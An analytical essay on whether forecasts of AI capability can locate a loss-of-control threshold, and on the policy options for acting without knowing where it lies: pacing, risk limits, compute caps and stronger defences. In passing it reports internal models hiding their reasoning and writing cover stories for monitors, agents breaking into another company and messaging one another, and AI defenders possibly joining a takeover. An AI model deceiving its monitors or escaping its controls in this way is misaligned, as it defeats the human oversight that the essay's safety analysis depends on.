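If a developer knew, before training its next three models, exactly what each would score on every existing test, it could tell which model would first cross any safety threshold defined as a test score. It could then stop before training that model. It would also know when its current tests would become too easy, and could commission harder ones in time.

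The forecast would still not establish whether the third model would be above the unrecoverable threshold, partly because it covers only abilities that someone has thought to test. Scores also don't show what a model would do with a real chance to seize power, how much access customers will give it, or how good the world's defences will be by then. A forecast that included all this would settle the matter, but people would in effect have to locate the threshold before they could make one.

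### Dating a line and dating a threshold

Time horizons give a rough idea of how much uncertainty a perfect forecast would leave. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the doubling time is D months, models reach a horizon of H hours after

D × log₂(H / 27)

months. Take the proposed line of two working months, or about 346 hours. Reaching it takes 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the November rate. If the doubling time could be anything from three to five months, the date could fall between 11 and 18 months away, a range of about seven months.

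Now suppose we want to predict when AI will reach the unrecoverable threshold, and that this threshold could be anywhere from a tenth of 346 hours to ten times 346 hours.

| | Threshold known to be 346 hours | Threshold anywhere from 35 to 3,460 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubling time known to be 3.6 months** | 13 months away | 1 to 25 months away |
| **Doubling time anywhere from 3 to 5 months** | 11 to 18 months away | 1 to 35 months away |

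With both the threshold and the doubling time uncertain, the possible dates span 34 months. A perfect forecast of capability would reduce that span to 24 months, while knowing the threshold would reduce it to seven, even without better forecasts. Researchers would have to narrow the threshold's range from hundredfold to about fourfold before it caused as little uncertainty as the doubling time does.

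The hundredfold range is only an illustration, since nobody has a method for estimating the real range. The example also assumes that the threshold can be expressed as a time horizon. That may not be possible, because two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in stealth, permissions and how well their copies work together.

It also matters which tasks are used to measure the time horizon. Naam found a 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal figure. That is about five doublings, so a 346-hour horizon on benchmarks could arrive a year and a half before a 346-hour horizon on a company's own work. The delay could be longer, because Naam reports that the gap is growing.

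### A forecast of loss, with the abilities left blank

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a forecast that shows the problem clearly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at point i in a text of N tokens, its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

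−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and accepts that developers may not be testing for them yet. A developer could therefore predict exactly when a model would reach that range and still not know what to prepare for.

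The record so far supports Pachocki's caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reasoning and later stages of training, but someone who had known those scores in 2023 might have expected very little progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which companies teach models to solve problems and write code. Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

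Pretraining loss has not been easy to forecast either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. Models would take 11 months to pass through Pachocki's range, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. Toby Ord suspects the change is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

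### When a forecast changes a decision

A better forecast is useful to developers if it could change what they do. Suppose the time horizon of a company's next model is equally likely to be one or three doublings beyond that of its current model. The company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the unrecoverable threshold lies within the next ten doublings, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. The risk of crossing the threshold is then 2 per cent if the next model is one doubling ahead and 6 per cent if it is three, or 4 per cent on average.

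If the company will accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, it should not train the model without a forecast. With a perfect forecast, it can go ahead whenever the step turns out to be the smaller one. If it accepts only 1 per cent, it should not train the model either way, and if it accepts as much as 10 per cent, it can train the model either way. The forecast also doesn't help a company that accepts 3 per cent but thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the threshold is within ten doublings, because even the smaller step then carries a risk of 8 per cent. The value of the forecast therefore depends on how likely the company thinks it is that the threshold is within that range, and a capability forecast doesn't provide that probability.

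For a company that has such a belief, forecasts help in several ways, one of which is showing how much time it has. Most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, according to Clymer and colleagues, and the two-working-month line is 13 months away. A company that wanted two years to prepare before that line would need a forecast to work out how much to slow down. It would have to stretch the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 6.5, slowing progress to a little over half its present speed.

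Forecasts also make surprises smaller. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 60 per cent chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours. At the November pace, that range covers about five months of progress. A company that had planned for the whole range would have been prepared for a time horizon of 27 hours.

If a company learns that its next model would be three doublings ahead, it can instead train three models, each one doubling ahead of the last, and test each before training the next. This gives the company two extra chances to stop, and if it does cross the threshold, it will probably overshoot by less. But it does not reduce the total risk if the company takes every step regardless of the results.

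Companies can also use forecasts to clear models that will be far below every candidate threshold. Most new models are not frontier models, and a company planning a cheap one with a two-hour time horizon can point to more than a year of public use of GPT-5, which had a similar horizon. This works less well at the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already said that models have crossed thresholds for hacking and automated research, and a forecast that the next model will be stronger can't clear it on those thresholds.

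### Dates without reasons

A forecast gives the date when models will cross a safety line but doesn't show that the line is in the right place. For example, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposed the two-month line. In the discussion below the essay, its author agreed that pausing right away would be ideal, but thought a red line in the future was more politically acceptable. Political acceptability is a sensible reason to propose a line, but it has nothing to do with how capable an AI system must be to escape human control for good. Once people have calculated that models will cross the line at the end of 2027, they can easily mistake that date for the date when loss of control becomes possible.

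The date also looks more exact than it is. METR found that the trend in time horizons is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are tested, so changing the tasks can move the date even if AI hasn't changed. Newsroom America reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

Climate policy has had a similar problem. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord presented 2°C of warming as the scientific view of what would be dangerous, although scientists had not agreed that a threshold lay there. A year later in Cancún, negotiators were considering 1.5°C. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that talk of tipping points leads people to confuse such policy benchmarks with properties of the climate. It also argues that tipping points are too uncertain, and seem too abstract, to prompt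 action effectively.

### Experiments on avoiding an unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested whether people will cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold when they don't know where it is. Their first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups cooperated to avoid a catastrophe when they knew its threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

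*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied the amount of uncertainty. In the experiment, 500 students played in 50 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, which stood for emissions cuts, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and ten more cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few to reach the threshold, everyone lost €15. The players made non-binding pledges and then decided once how many chips to buy.

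The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, which a group could reach if each player bought all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe, and one player considers buying one fewer. The player would save €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05. If everyone knows the threshold, buying one fewer costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, it only raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. Contributing in full is therefore worthwhile for the player only if

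15 / R ≥ 0.95

which means that R can be at most 15.8. With a range of ten chips, the expected loss from buying one fewer is €1.50, which is more than the saving. With a range of 20, it is only €0.75. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that cooperation would break down somewhere between the two.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
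|---|---|---|
| **Exactly 150** | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| **140 to 160** | None | 55 per cent |
| **135 to 165** | None | 46 per cent |
| **100 to 200** | None for certain; one had a 7 per cent chance | 18 per cent |

Even with the widest range, a group could have guaranteed its safety by buying all 200 chips, which would have left each player with €30. If everyone bought only the cheap chips, each player finished with about €20. The students could see that safety was better for the group, but each did better by leaving the cost to others.

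In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a longer game that is closer to having a perfect forecast. Groups of six paid into a common fund over ten rounds, and after each round they saw exactly how much everyone had paid, so they always knew the fund's total. When groups also knew that they needed $120, 90 per cent reached it, but when the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent paid in $120, its average value.

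Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. The share rose to only 40 per cent when the warning was that the target lay within 30 per cent of $120, and to 70 per cent when it was within 10 per cent. Each version had ten groups, so that difference could be due to chance.

Knowing the threshold is not always enough either. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a further experiment with 750 people. Every group reached a known target that required half of its money, but only 64 per cent reached a known target that required three quarters. When the higher target was uncertain, 28 per cent of groups paid in its average value. Some groups began with a lower, uncertain target and learned halfway through that the real target was higher. They paid in more after the warning,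 but did not significantly outperform groups that had faced the uncertain higher target from the start.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

AI companies face a similar temptation. A company that holds back bears most of the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit of staying below the threshold. The uncertainty is also much greater. In the 2014 experiment, cooperation failed when the top of the range was only 14 per cent above the bottom, while in the dating example the top was a hundred times the bottom. The players also knew that every value in their range was equally likely, whereas AI developers don't know the probabilities. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the probabilities.

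A larger potential loss, by contrast, favors cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, the widest range of possible thresholds that people can tolerate and still cooperate is proportional to what they stand to lose. If the penalty had been €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been 158 chips, and the theory would have predicted cooperation in every version. Developers who believe that they and their families could die have far more to lose than €150. But many doubt that there is a threshold at all, which reduces the loss they expect. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the threshold exists would treat a €150 penalty much like one of €15.

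Another difference is that if one player in these games bought too few chips, another could make up for it by buying more. One AI company above the unrecoverable threshold might be enough to cause a disaster however careful the rest were. Restraint by a single company therefore achieves less than it would in the game, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. On the other hand, only a handful of companies are near the frontier, and governments can impose rules on them, which no one could do with the students.

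Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to choose values for such a game that match real climate negotiations, and matching AI development would be harder still. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about what companies would do. More generally, people who know exactly where they are can still fail to stop before a threshold they all want to avoid if they don't know where it is.

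An uncertain threshold can still be useful. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. In another experiment they describe, adding a target halfway through modestly improved a group's chances of reaching the final one. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of a threshold is too weak a deterrent, countries need to enforce cooperation in other ways. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

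### Urgency or outcome

MIRI holds that the location of dangerous thresholds affects how soon people must act but not the outcome if they don't. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to its case. The argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. If development continues, MIRI expects it to pass the threshold beyond which people cannot recover, wherever that is, and the resulting systems to kill everyone.

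Thresholds matter to MIRI because they could leave very little time to respond. The supplement compares waiting for clear signs of danger to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon, even though the first half of that journey took millions of years and the second half took two days.

For someone who accepts this argument, neither a perfect forecast nor the exact location of the threshold would change the main decision, which is to stop building towards superintelligence. In the dating example, the threshold is between one and 25 months away, and MIRI would recommend a halt at either end of that range.

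Other safety researchers think the outcome depends heavily on where the threshold is. If AI systems roughly as capable as human experts exist for several years before any system could take over, people can study them and use them for safety research. One critic of MIRI's case guessed that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. If the threshold is below the level at which AI becomes useful for safety research, people won't have that opportunity.

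The two views differ mainly on whether safety work on weaker systems can succeed, which a forecast of test scores doesn't settle. In the dating example, suppose that 18 months of such work would be enough to make AI systems safe, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 35 and 3,460 hours. At the present pace, the work has about a 30 per cent chance of finishing before AI reaches the threshold. If companies halved the pace, the chance would be about 68 per cent. The threshold's location and the pace would then affect the outcome as well as its date. But if no work on weaker systems would be enough, the chance is zero at any pace, and MIRI is right that the location changes only the date.

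Even MIRI's policy depends partly on where the threshold is, because a halt must take effect before models reach it. At the low end of the example, models would reach it less than six weeks after METR's November measurements, far too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

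## Choosing rules that do not need the threshold's location

A company can't follow a rule to stop just below the unrecoverable threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold is. Companies, legislators and researchers have therefore proposed rules that don't require knowing its location. A developer might have to argue that its model is safe, keep its estimated risk under a limit, advance slowly, or stop far below any level that anyone considers dangerous. People could also strengthen the world's defences, which would raise the threshold. But each of these rules works only for some locations of the threshold, so anyone who adopts one is still guessing where it is.

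### Arguments in place of test scores

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has described what a developer should be able to argue at each level of risk, instead of listing fixed safeguards. If people rely heavily on a model that can reach sensitive systems, Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" that the model will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first, the developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to do this. When that becomes harder to show, the developer may also have to restrict the model's access, review its code, monitor it, and show that it has no tendency to deceive. The standard rises again once AI automates research, because AI systems may then produce much of the evidence and be able to manipulate it.

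An argument can cover things that a capability score leaves out. The model that ran ten data centres and the one that ran 950 had identical scores, but a developer could not honestly make the same argument for both.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends on tests that can still show it to be well below the threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are running out, although companies use them to justify releasing models. Developers must then rely on monitoring and on evidence about the model's aims. This approach assumes that models reach the threshold before they can fool the people assessing them, but the order may be the reverse. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models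 have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for their monitors. If models can fool their assessors before they could take over, developers may be unable to tell a bad safety argument from a good one when it matters.

Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide. For now, it will not commit to following its own recommendations unless it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

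### A limit on estimated risk

Other industries often decide in advance how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

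A risk limit applies directly to what people want to avoid, and makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it took was acceptable. But it requires a risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates for AI too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

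For loss of control, applying a limit on risk still requires an estimate of where the threshold lies. Suppose a company accepts a 0.01 per cent risk of disaster for each new model, and that a model above the unrecoverable threshold would have a 10 per cent chance of causing one. One adviser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the threshold lies within the next ten doublings of capability, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. A model one doubling ahead then carries a risk of 0.2 per cent, which is 20 times the limit. Another adviser puts the chance that the threshold lies within those ten doublings at 0.1 per cent, so the same model carries a risk of 0.001 per cent, a tenth of the limit. The company may go ahead under the second estimate but not the first, although the advisers disagree only about where the threshold is.

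A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress would limit when the government could block a model's release or use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft covers three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' controls.

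The required harm of $1 billion is small for this subject, since it falls within the mildest of Apollo Research's three grades. The word "imminent" is more of a problem, because a model that had crossed the threshold might wait for a better opportunity, or might have corrupted its successors in ways that would take years to show. The government might then have no evidence of an imminent risk until it was too late to act.

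### Limits on pace

Another approach is to limit how fast AI advances. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its existing processes and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be critically good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never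 before paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

OpenAI used the time to improve its defences. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. In July, the first alert came after 11 days. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company in a race would be tempted to do without it.

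Pacing depends on the threshold being far enough away for the extra time to be useful. If the next model will cross it, training that model more slowly only delays the crossing, unless people use the delay to make the model safer or strengthen the world's defences. Pacing also requires a way to measure how fast capability is growing.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' chains of thought. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, as some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models illustrate. Companies can change the figure by altering the training recipe or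 the format of the test. A limit on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

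Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Kaplan's broader answer is to track overall capability along with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

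A government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would give the government this power, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860, or five working months.

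Inspectors would then have to check that companies were complying. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies shift their chips from capabilities research to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, the share used for that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that their basic accounting method could not reliably verify this if companies tried to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

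How much AI development must slow depends on how long safety work will take. Amodei wants speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement.

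Some companies may plan to hurry now and slow down only near the limit of what they can control. One critic, CA23 (2026), interprets Anthropic's conduct as such a plan in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, and expects the company's lead over competitors to allow less than a month of slowing down when the time comes. Any company following such a plan would have to recognise the limit before crossing it, which is the problem that pacing was supposed to avoid.

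### A cap far below every candidate

MIRI wants development to stop well before any level that might be dangerous. The international agreement it proposed in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. They do not claim to have calculated this number, but they think a low one is safest because nobody knows what amount would be fatal.

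A cap on computing power is practical because people can measure and predict how much a model will use before training begins. But Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap of 10²⁴ would be a hundredth of that. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a company could match a 10²⁶ run while staying under the cap after a little over four years. MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well.

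The cap assumes that the threshold is above anything people can build under it. Because MIRI would let people keep using current AI, the cap also assumes that the threshold is above existing models. That second assumption was easier to make in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company. If existing models are already above the threshold in the most exposed settings, such as running large numbers of data centres, a ban on training new ones would not be enough.

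If the threshold is very high, the cap would delay medical and scientific progress by many years for little gain in safety. Countries that suspected this would have a reason to leave the agreement. A low cap is still the best protection of the four against a threshold just above today's models, if people can enforce it.

### Raising the threshold

People can move the unrecoverable threshold, because it depends on what the rest of the world can do to stop an AI system. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* recommends trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over, by keeping power widely distributed, including power from AI, and by continually improving defensive technology.

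Suppose the capability of AI models is three doublings below the threshold and doubles every 3.6 months. If the threshold stays where it is, models reach it in about 11 months. If better defences double the threshold every six months, models take 27 months to reach it, and if the threshold doubles as fast as capability does, they never reach it. People can benefit from raising the threshold without knowing where it is, as long as models have not already crossed it, but they would need to know its location to tell whether they had raised it enough.

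Improving defences therefore fails if AI gains power faster than defenders can respond. Carlsmith writes that this could happen if, for example, an AI system copies itself, improves itself quickly, or starts far enough ahead. The defences may also consist largely of other AI systems, which could in principle join the attack. OpenAI already expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on defences that couldn't take part in a takeover, such as AI that does not act as an agent, tools whose workings people can verify, and people themselves. But he thinks it will be hard to avoid AI agents entirely if AI development continues unabated. He also favours technologies that make defence easier than attack.

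Better defences and a limit on pace work well together, because slower progress leaves more time to build the defences. Better defences do some good wherever the threshold is, so they are the safest choice for someone with no idea of its location. However, a developer cannot use them to decide when to stop.

### Before release, or before training

A rule also has to apply at some stage, such as training, internal use or release. Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI report that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training.

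Using a model only inside the company removes some dangers. Criminals can't sign up for it, and the company can see and restrict everything it does. These are good reasons to hold back a model whose main danger is misuse.

These reasons are weaker if the danger is loss of control, because an AI company is one of the most sensitive places a model can work. In its policy, Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to be greatest among models that AI companies use extensively themselves. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require approval before an advanced model's release. If that is its only check, it would not cover internal tests either.

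Keeping models internal also deprives other people of information and protection. METR was reassured about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because no major incident followed its release, and nobody can collect that kind of evidence about a model the public never uses. Defenders outside the few companies with the strongest AI would have to use weaker systems, which is the opposite of the spread of power that Carlsmith recommends. Releasing the model would give those defenders stronger AI, but copies would also run in many more places, with permissions the developer does not control.

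To cover internal use, a rule has to apply by the time a company first gives a model tools. The July incident suggests that this means during training, because that is when OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages. A rule that applied before training would have to rely on a forecast, because there would be no model to test. OpenAI's decision to study smaller runs before starting its largest is one way to improve that forecast, although a small model may be safe only because of its size.
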